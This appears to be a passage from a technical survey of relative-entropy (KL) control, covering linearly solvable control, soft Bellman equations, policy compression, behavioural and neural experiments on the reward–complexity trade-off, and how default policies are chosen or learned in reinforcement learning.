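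Todorov applied this to a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. With ρ = 40, rounding recovered the correct distance from every node to a chosen destination. The value of ρ can't be arbitrarily large, because the computer eventually rounds exp(−ρ) to zero. The calculation was about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the problem. Todorov suspected that it would also beat dedicated shortest-path algorithms but hadn't compared them thoroughly.

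In the second test, the agent had to repair a machine over 50 time steps. The machine has 100 possible conditions, tends to deteriorate, and costs more to run in worse condition. At each step, the agent chooses one of ten levels of spending on repairs, so this is an ordinary problem in which the agent can't set transition probabilities freely.

Todorov chose the state costs and the default so that each repair option had the same cost in his framework as in the original problem:

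q(s) + D(p(·|s,a)‖π0(·|s)) = original cost of action a in state s

After solving the linear equations, he replaced each optimal transition distribution with the closest one that a real repair option could produce. The R² between the estimated and true future costs was 0.993. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimal policy, and a random policy performed 64% worse.

These are good results, but Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. In his earlier grid-world test, the estimated costs were lower than the true ones, as he expected, because the agent could choose transition probabilities that no real action produces. The default in these tests was chosen to make the costs match, so divergence from it isn't evidence of how long an agent would have to deliberate.

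### Why several good routes are better than one

Because z is an average over default trajectories, every additional good route raises it. Todorov compares two states at the same distance from a goal. At one, every move starts a shortest path, so the agent follows its default without any control cost. At the other, it has to steer towards one particular neighbour, which adds a control cost of 0.6. He describes the difference as a preference for error tolerance.

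Suppose a junction has four exits that the default takes equally often. If all four lead to the goal equally well, the agent can follow the default with no penalty. If only one does and the others are dead ends, taking it every time incurs a penalty of log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. An agent without the KL penalty would value the two junctions equally.

This relates directly to the size of the solution space. If dead ends have infinite cost and all other states are free, z(s) is the probability that the default reaches the goal from s. The future cost v(s) is then the negative logarithm of z(s), which is exactly the decision complexity that Ortega and colleagues derived from random search. For 20 such junctions in a row, each with one good exit, v is 27.7 nats.

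An agent that drew whole trajectories from the default would need an average of 4²⁰ draws, or about 1.1 trillion, to get one that succeeded. If it knew the desirability, z, of every state, it could settle each junction before moving on, and would need about 80 draws in total. The divergence is the same in both cases, but the second agent needs fewer draws because it has already calculated z.

### Continuous time

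In a continuous system such as a robot arm, the default is how the system moves without control, as it drifts and is disturbed by noise. The agent applies a push u, which can shift the average next position but can't reshape the distribution of next positions arbitrarily.

Over a short time h, the noise has variance hσ² and the push moves the average by hu. For two normal distributions with the same variance, relative entropy is the squared difference in their averages divided by twice the variance:

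D = (hu)² / (2hσ²) = h u² / (2σ²)

The divergence therefore becomes a quadratic penalty on control effort, which engineers already used. A push of 2 for one second adds 2 nats to the divergence if the noise level σ is 1, and 8 nats if σ is 0.5. Without noise, any push makes the divergence infinite, because the default never leaves its path.

Todorov acknowledges that this link between noise and the cost of control is a limitation, though raising the state costs can partly offset it. He considers it more serious that control and noise must be able to cause the same changes of state. For example, the framework can't represent a sideways gust of wind acting on a car whose driver can only accelerate and brake.

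The desirability still satisfies a linear equation, but it is now a differential equation. In a simulation of a car parking on a hill, his method found a controller as good as those from two standard methods, in about a tenth of the time taken by policy iteration and a hundredth of that taken by value iteration. Robotics researchers still use the transformation. *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) uses a single learned quantity to set both the noise and the cost of control.

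### When the agent doesn't control chance

Most agents can choose their actions but not what happens next. The right recursion for them penalises divergence only in the actions:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = (1/α) log Σ π0(a|s) exp(α Q(s,a))

This is the soft Bellman equation, written here with rewards. Q is the value of taking an action and V is the certainty-equivalent of being in a state. The best policy is the Boltzmann policy with Q in place of the immediate reward. The agent takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes and applies the exponential formula only to its own choices.

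It is easy to get this wrong by treating whole trajectories as options and applying the Boltzmann formula to them. That gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/α) log E[exp(α V(s'))]

An unlikely but very good outcome can dominate this average. Levine explains that the agent then plans as if it could influence the environment by accepting a penalty, and may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

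Suppose the commuter's tunnel saves 30 minutes on 10% of mornings and loses 10 minutes on the rest, for an average loss of 6 minutes, while the bridge neither saves nor loses time. With her usual default of 20% tunnel and a penalty weight of two minutes per nat, she takes the tunnel on 1.2% of mornings under the soft Bellman equation. Under the trajectory version, the tunnel's value is 25.4 minutes saved, because she plans as if it will be clear almost every time. She therefore takes the bridge only about once in 80,000 mornings and loses an average of 6 minutes a day.

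The imaginary judge approves good outcomes, so lucky trajectories are overrepresented among those that win approval. Conditioning on approval therefore changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting optimism as an artefact of exact inference.

Levine's remedy is to fix the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimise only the policy. The environment's factors then cancel, as in the chain rule, which leads to the soft Bellman equation. Statisticians call this structured variational inference, which means finding the closest match to a posterior within a restricted family of distributions.

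The problem doesn't arise if each action has only one possible result. In text generation, for example, the next state is always the existing text plus the new token, so the problem doesn't affect the Bayesian interpretation of language-model training.

### Separate weights for policy and chance

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, put both versions in one framework by giving the policy and the environment separate weights. The policy keeps its inverse temperature α, while chance has its own, written here as α_c:

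Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/α_c) log E[exp(α_c V(s'))]

V(s) is calculated as before. A positive α_c makes the agent optimistic about chance and a negative one makes it pessimistic. As α_c approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. For the commuter with α = 0.5, the results are:

| Weight on chance, α_c | Value of the tunnel (minutes) | Share of mornings in the tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- |
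| 0.5 | 25.4 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 95% |
| Near 0 | −6.0 | 1.2% |
| −0.5 | −9.8 | 0.2% |

When α_c equals α, the two formulas combine into a single linear equation for the desirability. Bhole and colleagues show that the path-integral form and the ability to combine solutions also require equal weights. Since α is positive, an agent that doesn't control chance gets these properties only by being optimistic about chance outcomes. In the commuter's case, the linear equation would be easy to solve but would lead to terrible decisions.

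To keep a linear equation with a cautious agent, Dvijotham and Todorov had to replace relative entropy with a Rényi divergence. They interpret their method as a game in which the agent proposes transition probabilities, then an adversary changes them to raise costs and incurs a relative-entropy penalty for doing so. The adversary becomes stronger as their risk parameter rises. At a value of 1, the adversary exactly undoes the agent's changes, and the system follows the default. Above 1, the system moves towards higher costs than it would without control.

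Besides facing chance outcomes, an agent may not know their odds. Grau-Moya and colleagues apply a second weight to the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, so it can lean towards the best or worst model it finds plausible. They tested this in a grid world with a goal, holes to avoid, and some tiles that moved the agent in unknown ways.

An optimistic agent took routes across the unknown tiles, while a pessimistic one avoided them. With α = 11, both kinds of agent took narrow corridors because these were shorter. With α = 3, they chose wide ones because a random move in a narrow corridor could have landed them in a hole. When the agent could learn from experience, optimism encouraged it to explore, and this effect faded as its beliefs became more certain with data. A low α also encouraged exploration, but the random moves continued and could reduce its long-run reward.

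### Decision trees with a different α at each node

Ortega and colleagues go further and give every point in a decision tree its own inverse temperature. At node s, each branch x has a default probability π0(x|s), an immediate reward R(x|s) and a value F(sx) for the node it leads to. The value of node s is

F(s) = (1/α(s)) log Σ π0(x|s) exp(α(s) [R(x|s) + F(sx)])

The agent works backwards from the ends of the tree. As in a single decision, the formula can approximate a maximum, an average or a minimum, depending on α. A tree with large α at the agent's nodes and α near zero at the environment's nodes reproduces expectimax, the standard rule for planning against chance. If α is very negative at the environment's nodes instead, the tree reproduces minimax, the rule for playing against a perfect opponent. Games with both dice and an opponent, such as backgammon, need maximum, average and minimum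 nodes.

An agent with α = 1 goes left or right, and then chance or an opponent determines the reward. Going left leads to 0 or 10, and going right leads to 4 or 5. The default distribution gives even odds at every node. If chance decides the reward, left is worth 5 and right 4.5, so the agent goes left 62% of the time. Against a weak opponent with α = −0.1, left is worth 3.8 and right 4.5, so the agent goes left 33% of the time. Against a perfect opponent, left is worth 0 and right 4, and the agent goes left less than 2% of the time.

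The tree needs no new theory beyond the one-step case. Ortega and colleagues start with a single choice among whole sequences, split off the first step, and repeat. To give a node a different inverse temperature α', they rescale its utilities around the certainty-equivalent F:

new utility = F + (α/α') × (old utility − F)

This leaves the policy and the certainty-equivalent unchanged. The earlier example with poor, fair and good options used rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1. An agent with α = 2 and rewards of 0.28, 0.78 and 1.28 would behave identically. So would an agent with α = −1 and rewards of 1.12, 0.12 and −0.88, even though it favours low rewards.

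An observer who sees only behaviour can't tell whether a node represents a friend or an enemy. Ortega and colleagues note that a cautious minimax problem is equivalent to one in which the agent picks a harmful action, hoping that its environment will save it.

The paper also extends rejection sampling to trees, so the agent can draw a good sequence without calculating any values of F. When α changes from one node to the next, the sampler needs several successful draws from the lower branch instead of one. The required number of successful draws is the upper node's α divided by the lower node's. The paper's text inverts this ratio, but its pseudocode is correct.

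The method becomes awkward for ordinary chance events, whose α should be close to zero. If the agent has α = 1 and chance has α = 0.01, the sampler needs 100 successes in a row from the chance branch before it can accept the action. The required number of successes grows without limit as chance's α approaches zero, the value that gives a true average.

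## Trading reward against a simpler policy

An agent that responds differently to each situation needs more information about its surroundings than one that always behaves the same way. If the default, q, is the same in every situation, the agent's average divergence from q is the sum of two parts. The first is how much its actions depend on the situation, and the second is how far its overall distribution of actions is from q. When q matches that overall distribution, the second part is zero, and the agent is penalised only for using information about the situation.

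### Splitting the divergence in two

Call each situation a state, s, which occurs with probability P(s). Averaging the policy over states gives the agent's overall action frequencies:

π̄(a) = Σₛ P(s) π(a|s)

The average divergence from q is then

Σₛ P(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(π̄‖q)

where I(S;A) is the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S;A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π̄(a)]

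We can prove this by writing the ratio π(a|s)/q(a) as π(a|s)/π̄(a) times π̄(a)/q(a), so that its logarithm is a sum of two terms. The average of the first term is I(S;A) by definition. The second term depends only on the action, so we can average it using just the overall frequencies π̄(a), which gives D(π̄‖q).

Suppose half of the commuter's mornings are wet. She takes the tunnel on 60% of dry mornings and never on wet ones, so she takes it on 30% of mornings overall. Her average divergence from her 20% habit is 0.30 nats. Of this, 0.27 is the mutual information between weather and route, and the remaining 0.03 comes from taking the tunnel on 30% of mornings instead of 20%.

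D(π̄‖q) is zero when q equals π̄ and positive otherwise, so for any policy, the state-independent default that minimises the average divergence is the agent's average behaviour, π̄. With that default, the average divergence is I(S;A), the policy complexity. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state, and with N actions it is at most log N.

A policy can be far from a fixed default without being complex. Taking the tunnel every morning, whatever the weather, is 1.609 nats from the commuter's habit but has zero complexity. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, note that KL control doesn't directly address how much information flows from the environment to the agent. For multi-step problems, they propose measuring this flow with directed information, which counts only what the agent could already know when it acts.

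Policy complexity also differs from the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It equals the entropy of the overall action frequencies minus the average entropy within each state. An entropy bonus rewards only the within-state entropy, so it favours random behaviour. *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) points out that a complexity penalty is the same for an agent that always takes the same action as for one that acts at random in every state. Policy complexity therefore doesn't measure how many different actions the agent uses.

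### Finding the best compressed policy

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits per symbol needed to reproduce a message within a given average error. *Decision, Inference, and Information* applies it to choosing actions. The state corresponds to the message, the action to its reproduction, and the loss from a poor action to the error. A limit on policy complexity is then a limit on the capacity of the channel from states to actions.

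An agent that maximises expected reward minus λ I(S;A) has the best policy

π*(a|s) ∝ π̄(a) exp(α r(s,a))

This is the Boltzmann policy with the agent's average behaviour as its default. But that average depends on the policy, so each has to be consistent with the other. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a way to solve such problems in 1972:

1. Start with a default that gives every action a positive probability.
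2. Calculate the Boltzmann policy for each state.
3. Replace the default with the average of these policies over states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the default stops changing.

Step 2 finds the best policy for the current default, and step 3 finds the default that minimises the divergence penalty for the current policy, so the objective never falls. The starting default must give every action a positive probability, because an action that starts at zero would stay there.

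Running the algorithm for a range of α values traces the reward–complexity frontier, the highest average reward attainable at each level of policy complexity. The slope of the frontier is λ, as it is with a limit on divergence.

The number of bits in Shannon's theory is an average that an agent can generally approach only by encoding many states together. An agent that has to respond to one state at a time usually needs more bits.

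### Two lights and two keys

Suppose a light is red or blue equally often, and an agent earns 1 for pressing the key of the same colour and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, the best default is an even split between the keys. The agent then presses the right key with probability exp(α)/(1 + exp(α)):

| α | Average reward | Policy complexity (bits) | Extra reward per extra bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | unlimited |
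| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Without limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first 0.16 bits of divergence raise the average reward by 0.23, but the last 0.13 bits raise it by only 0.02. At α = 2, the agent gets about three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing with less than half the bits that perfect matching requires.

Now suppose the light is red 80% of the time. With α = 2 and an even split as the starting default, the algorithm raises the default's share of red presses to 73%, then 81%, then 85%, and eventually 89%. Under the final policy, the agent presses the red key 98% of the time when the light is red and 53% of the time when it is blue. It earns 0.88 on average, and its complexity falls from 0.47 to 0.19 bits. If α is below log 4, or 1.39, the agent ignores the light and always presses red, earning 0.80 with zero complexity.

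If the default were fixed at an even split, the agent would get each light wrong 12% of the time at α = 2. Policy compression therefore predicts a specific mistake, choosing an action in a rare state because it is right in common states.

Closeness to the frontier is weaker evidence of compression, because random slips can also put someone there. Suppose a person always knows the right key but their finger slips on 12% of trials, so their average reward is 0.88. If both lights are equally common, their policy has a complexity of 0.47 bits and lies exactly on the frontier. If red appears 80% of the time, the same slip rate gives a complexity of 0.32 bits, well above the minimum of 0.19 bits needed to earn that reward.

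### Key presses under time pressure

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, looked for this mistake in three learning tasks with 200 online participants. On each trial, participants saw one of three images, pressed one of three keys, and learned whether they had earned a point. Each task compared a control condition with a condition that should make people's choices depend more on their most frequent key:

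| Change from the control condition | Policy complexity | Average reward | Bias towards the frequent key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image appears on 60% of trials instead of a third | No clear change | Higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key is right for all three images | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Participants have one second to respond instead of two | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | 0.32 |

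The numbers in brackets and in the last column are effect sizes (Cohen's d), calculated here as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The first two rows give separate bias figures for two images.

In the first task, when people got a rarer image wrong, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, although the other wrong key earned the same reward. In the second, two of the images each had two keys that always earned a point, and people preferred the one that also worked for the third image. Neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor a version with working memory predicts these preferences, because both treat equally rewarding keys alike.

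Random mistakes under time pressure would also reduce policy complexity, so the type of mistake is more informative. In this task, two of the three images had the same correct key. When people had to hurry, they pressed that key more often for the third image, but they didn't make more of the comparable mistakes with a less common key. The rewards were the same under both deadlines, so adjusting utilities to fit the choices can't explain the change.

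People with more complex policies took longer to respond (correlations between 0.51 and 0.67). A person's policy complexity in one task also correlated with their policy complexity in the others (0.43 to 0.57). Lai and Gershman say this could reflect either a stable limit on capacity or how much effort each person chose to make.

Five versions of policy compression generally fitted better than three models with no complexity penalty, but the five were hard to tell apart. The models were fitted to both choices and response times, and the two groups used different formulas for response time, so the better fit can't be attributed to the complexity penalty alone. The biases towards particular keys are more convincing evidence, although most participants were below the frontier and must have had other sources of error.

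The theory also predicts that the bias grows when people have more images to remember, because the same capacity has to cover more states. In earlier data from 40 people, Lai and Gershman found that the bias increased slightly with the number of images, but possibly not steadily.

### Considering fewer options

An agent can simplify a decision by paying less attention to the state or by considering fewer actions. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) studied both methods in a task with six images and seven keys. For each image, one key earned 1 point, five lost 0.18, and the seventh was a safe choice that always earned 0.2. Participants saw the right answers before training, then did the task with deadlines of 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds, losing a point whenever they missed one. The analysis excluded people who missed 20 or more deadlines,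 which left 75 of the 101 recruited.

With longer deadlines, people had more complex policies, earned more, used more of the keys and chose the safe key less often. Each of these effects was more than eight times its standard error. Responses were about 0.27 seconds longer for each additional bit of complexity.

The number of keys a policy uses matters separately from its complexity. Someone who masters three images and uses the safe key for the other three earns 0.60 on average, with a complexity of 1.79 bits. Someone who uses all six number keys and is right 88% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly, has almost the same complexity but earns 0.86. Similarly, participants with more complex policies fell further short of the frontier, but the shortfall grew less with complexity among those who used more keys.

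If "the size of the solution space" means the number of options an agent considers, policy complexity doesn't measure it directly. An agent that uses k keys has a complexity of at most log k, but it can press all seven keys at random and have zero complexity.

Liu and Gershman simulated how an agent might choose which options to consider in a task with 16 states and 32 actions. Favouring actions with a high average value across all states worked best when the agent considered few actions and had a simple policy. This may explain why people tend to suggest generally good things when asked for ideas. The benefit disappeared when the agent corrected statistically for having sampled those actions more often.

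The experiment recorded only which keys people pressed, not which ones they considered. The correlation of 0.67 between complexity and the number of keys also partly reflects the upper limit of log k, although Liu and Gershman found that this limit alone didn't explain the pattern.

Thirteen participants did worse than they would have by always pressing the safe key, and most of them used six or seven keys. Policy compression can't explain this, since always pressing the safe key requires no information about the images. In further simulations, agents with inaccurate estimates of the rewards failed in a similar way.

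### How close people and mice come to the frontier

Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, analysed a task in which 49 patients and 36 healthy people learned which key to press for each of two to six images. The patients had simpler policies on average. If this were just a reasonable choice to make less effort, their rewards should still have been on the frontier, the highest reward possible at each level of policy complexity. Both groups fell short of the frontier, and the patients fell further short. The shortfall was generally larger with more images and for people with simpler policies (the correlation between complexity and shortfall was about −0.6 in both groups).

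These data provide little evidence for a learned default in particular. Gershman and Lai fitted a learning model and found that most people's default stayed close to an even split between the keys, as in KL control with a fixed uniform default.

Mice came closer to the frontier in a task where they turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, analysed 55 sessions from five mice. The median session was 3.1% from the frontier. The mice were biased towards the direction they chose more often, especially when the pattern was faint. Removing this bias from the model worsened its Bayesian information criterion (BIC) score by 378, where a difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

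Gershman and Lak also looked for the penalty in the brain. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If learning also penalises complexity, the signal should be smaller after an action that is much more likely in that state than on average. They found this pattern, and leaving the penalty out of the model worsened the BIC by 228. But the penalty was correlated with the size of the reward (0.53), and the mice weren't randomly assigned to simple or complex policies, so the recordings don't show that complexity causes the smaller response.

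### A learning model with reaction times

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, extends policy compression to problems with many steps. Its algorithm, MI-SARSA, builds on SARSA, a standard method that learns the value of each action from the reward and the estimated value of the next action. MI-SARSA uses a running average of its own actions, π̄(a), as the default and subtracts λ log [π(a|s)/π̄(a)] from each reward.

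*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* tested the algorithm in two simulated grids, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff. A stronger penalty led to simpler policies and lower returns. The model's reaction times became short in most places but stayed longer near holes, near the goal and along the cliff edge, where a mistake could greatly reduce the return.

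The effect on reaction time is only a prediction. In the model's formula, reaction time increases with divergence, so penalising divergence is bound to shorten it. The simulations used arbitrary values for the formula's constants, and nobody fitted the model to human data.

Lai and Gershman's experiments suggest the formula is incomplete. In some conditions, people's policies became more complex as they learned, yet their responses became faster. To account for this, Lai and Gershman added a second term, the entropy of the policy in the current state, so that predicted response times fall as people become surer of what to do.

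### Habits, memory and similar-looking states

A preference for frequent actions could also come from habit. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people, including the schizophrenia data that Gershman and Lai used. The best-fitting model combines two processes. Working memory learns quickly from feedback but has limited capacity and soon forgets. A slower habit process strengthens whichever key the person pressed for an image, whether or not it was right.

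The evidence comes from which of two wrong keys people pressed. With only a few images to learn, they avoided mistakes they had already made. With six images, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that tested this. Late in learning, people in two datasets tended to repeat their earlier mistakes when there were many images. Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning predicted that people would continue to avoid past errors, and adding policy compression didn't correct that prediction.

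Collins's habit process applies to each image separately, so it doesn't by itself explain why people mistakenly press a key that is right for a different image. But all her models also include a general tendency to repeat key presses, which could explain these mistakes. None of the three models that Lai and Gershman compared with policy compression includes such a tendency. Their experiments therefore show that people favour frequent actions, but can't establish that people are limiting how much information they use.

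A model may fit behaviour well without identifying the mechanism behind it. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* compared 13 models of how mice choose. The five best all included some tendency to repeat choices, and their fits did not differ significantly, but their calculations ranged from simple learning rules to Bayesian inference.

Economists have tested the cost function itself in the theory of rational inattention, where people choose what to learn about the state before acting and the cost of learning is often proportional to mutual information. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) proved that the key behavioural property of this cost is "invariance under compression", which means that if two states give the same reward for every action, treating them as one doesn't change behaviour. This follows from the formula for the best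 policy, in which the state matters only through its rewards.

Mutual information ignores how alike two states look. Suppose an agent has to say whether a screen shows more than 50 dots. The theory predicts that 51 dots are as easy to classify as 90, since the right answer is the same. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) reports that one perceptual experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh contradicted invariance under compression. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found that, across its experiments, people were more attentive when the incentives were higher, but the results didn't fit a cost proportional to mutual information. A more general model, in which some states are harder to tell apart than others, fitted better.

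The mouse experiment had the same problem, because faint patterns on the left and right look alike. Gershman and Lak allowed for this uncertainty by smoothing the rewards across neighbouring contrast levels. Lai and Gershman's images were easy to tell apart, so this objection applies less to their results.

People may not always prefer simpler policies. Lai and Gershman cite evidence that in some games without an explicit reward, people seek more control over their environment, which can require a more complex policy.

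### Whether simpler policies generalise better

A policy that depends less on the details of each state might also do better in new situations, because it has less opportunity to memorise accidents of its training. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, gives a guarantee of this kind. Before training, choose a distribution P over whole policies. Then train on n independent tasks, with losses between 0 and 1, and end with a new distribution Q over policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q:

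average loss on new tasks ≤ average training loss + √([D(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)] / 2n)

With 1,000 training tasks and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.09 if D(Q‖P) is 10 nats and 0.23 if the divergence is 100 nats, so a smaller divergence gives a tighter guarantee.

But D(Q‖P) compares distributions over whole policies, whereas the penalty in relative-entropy control compares distributions over actions. The bound therefore favours simple policies only if P gives them more probability than other policies. With six images and seven keys, there are 117,649 tables that assign one key to each image. If P gives them all equal probability, choosing any one table with certainty gives a divergence of 11.7 nats. This includes the table that always uses the safe key, although its policy complexity is zero. If P instead gave half its probability to the seven tables that use only one key, split equally among them,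 choosing the safe-key table would give a divergence of 2.6 nats.

If P picks an action for each state independently from q, and Q does the same from π(·|s), then D(Q‖P) is the sum of D(π(·|s)‖q) over states. This sum can be very large when there are many states. P also has to be fixed before training, so q can't be the average behaviour that the agent learns from the same data. Low policy complexity alone therefore doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

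Malloy and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with an algorithm called the capacity-limited actor-critic. They compared it with Soft Actor-Critic, which uses an entropy bonus, and with a version whose complexity penalty faded during training. In the first test, agents moved along a chain of five states, and the best action in each state changed every 50,000 steps. The capacity-limited agents recovered quickly after each change and outperformed the others. But Malloy and colleagues had designed this task to bring out the differences. They drew the best actions from the same distribution each time, which made a learned default useful.

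They then trained agents to walk as a simulated ant or balance a double pendulum, and changed physical properties such as friction, mass and gravity by up to 10%. The capacity-limited agents kept more of their performance, especially in the ant task. The changes were small, and they trained only eight agents on the ant task.

More recent results show a clearer trade-off. In the 2026 simulations, MI-SARSA agents worked through 20 versions of each grid, with 100 attempts at each before the hazards moved. Agents with a stronger penalty lost less performance immediately after a change but reached lower returns by the end of each version. With a very strong penalty, performance sometimes rose after a change because the agents had learned so slowly that they were still improving. A small loss after a change therefore doesn't by itself show that what an agent learned is useful elsewhere.

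An agent may be able to avoid some of this loss by compressing less as it learns. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes a method that starts with a coarse version of a problem and adds detail once the remaining learning error is about as small as the error from the simplification. The method limits information about states and actions separately, which helps to show which of them a task depends on. In small simulated tasks, agents came close to the best possible performance while discarding much of this information. This supports the idea that many tasks don't need a complex policy, but it doesn't show how the agents would perform on new tasks.

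## Choosing or learning the default distribution

At a penalty weight of ten minutes per nat, the commuter takes the tunnel on 40% of mornings because her habit is to take it on 20%. With a different default, the same reward and penalty weight can lead her to take it always, never or anything in between:

| Default | Share of mornings in the tunnel |
| --- | --- |
| Her habit (20% tunnel) | 40% |
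| An even split | 73% |
| Her own previous policy, after five updates | 97% |
| A copy of her policy, learned from the same information | approaches 100% |
| A neighbour who never takes the tunnel | 0% |

A default that gives each road equal probability includes no assumption about which is better. Engineers use the previous policy as the default to keep learning stable, a learned default to reuse skills, and a default based on demonstrations to keep an agent close to what a person would do.

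### Moving the default with the policy

Because agents learn from limited, noisy experience, one large update can ruin a policy that worked. Trust-region methods, such as TRPO and PPO, reduce this risk by limiting how far each update can move the policy. The default is the agent's policy before the update, so it changes each time the agent updates.

These limits don't bound the total change. If each new policy is a Boltzmann policy with the previous one as its default, the exponentials multiply, and after n updates

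πₙ(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(n α r(a))

This is the best policy for the original default with λ divided by n. Five updates at ten minutes per nat therefore take the commuter to 97%, the same as a fixed default at two minutes per nat. Each new policy diverges from the previous one by at most about 0.12 nats, and the five divergences total 0.38 nats, but her final policy diverges from her original habit by 1.45 nats.

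When companies train language models to follow human preferences, they almost always keep the default fixed, according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025). Recent work on reasoning models often changes it during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty can come to dominate during long training, so that the policy hardly changes. To fix this, it periodically replaces the default with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also resets the default regularly, to stop a model rewarded more for shorter answers from suddenly losing its ability to reason.

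*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether resets help only by weakening the penalty. It kept the original default and divided λ by i in the i-th round of training, which gives the same best policy in each round as resets do, provided the earlier rounds converged. The shrinking penalty worked better than a constant one but not as well as resets, perhaps because resets hold the model near the good policies it has already found. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance after removing resets and the penalty together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

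### Hiding information from the default

An agent can also learn its default while it learns its policy. The default learns to predict the agent's actions, and the agent learns to earn reward while staying close to those predictions. If the default receives the same information as the policy, it can copy the policy, and the penalty falls to zero.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, prevented this by hiding part of the state from the default. As in policy compression, the best default is the agent's average behaviour, here averaged over situations that give the default the same input. A default that receives the positions of a robot's joints but not its destination can learn how to walk but not where to go.

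They tested this on three simulated bodies: a jumping ball with 3 actuators, a four-legged walker with 8 and a humanoid with 21. The tasks included reaching targets, pushing boxes and collecting apples in a maze. The baseline was an agent with an entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform default. When reward came only from reaching a goal, the walker and the humanoid learned considerably faster with a default that received only information about the body. The default made little or no difference when the reward gave constant feedback or the body was simple. Giving the default extra information, such as the position of a box, helped in only a few tasks.

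The four-legged agent's divergence from the default stayed low as it walked between targets but spiked near each target, where it had to stop and turn. Agents also learned a two-stage box task faster with a default from an earlier task, especially if the earlier task also involved pushing a box.

In one task, Galashov and colleagues compared a default that had some information hidden from it with an old copy of the policy that they updated every 100 steps. The old copy worked better than an entropy bonus, but the default with information hidden from it worked better still. They also point out that penalising divergence from an old copy doesn't automatically create a trust region in the strict sense, because that requires the penalised problem to have the same solutions as the original one.

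Galashov and colleagues got their clearest result on a set of 30 first-person video games. Earlier researchers had given agents a small, hand-picked list of actions, but Galashov and colleagues used all 648 combinations of movements. An agent with a uniform default over these combinations did poorly. All three learned defaults did better, including one that received no information and learned only how often the agent took each action, such as moving forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. Learning a default brought no gain with the hand-picked list, so a learned default apparently serves the same purpose as picking the actions by hand.

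The solution space still contained N = 648 candidates, but an agent drawing from the learned default would find useful ones sooner. The learned default also shows that a default can be the same in every state without being uniform. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a state-independent default makes the penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus, but this holds only if the default also gives every action the same probability.

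### Hierarchies and simpler defaults

*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) splits both the policy and the default into two levels. A high-level controller chooses an abstract action z, and a low-level controller turns it into movements. The divergence between the policy and the default is at most the divergence between their choices of z plus the average divergence between their movements given z. The agent is penalised on this sum, which is easier to compute than the divergence itself. If the policy and the default share a low-level controller, only the divergence between their choices of z remains.

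In tests with simulated bodies, the two-level agents learned faster than agents with a single-level default, and their advantage grew on harder tasks such as moving two boxes to two targets. Tirumala and colleagues also transferred the high-level controller between bodies, for example from a ball to a four-legged "ant". The new body's low-level controller had to learn what each abstract action meant. When it carries out these actions correctly, the high-level controller encounters familiar situations and stays close to its default, so low divergence can serve as a reward. In a small grid world, one body had to repeat an action eight times to move one square. The agent solved this version only with both the transferred controller and the divergence reward.

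A later paper, *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a default can represent hierarchical behaviour without having separate levels. With either approach, the designer still has to decide which information to hide.

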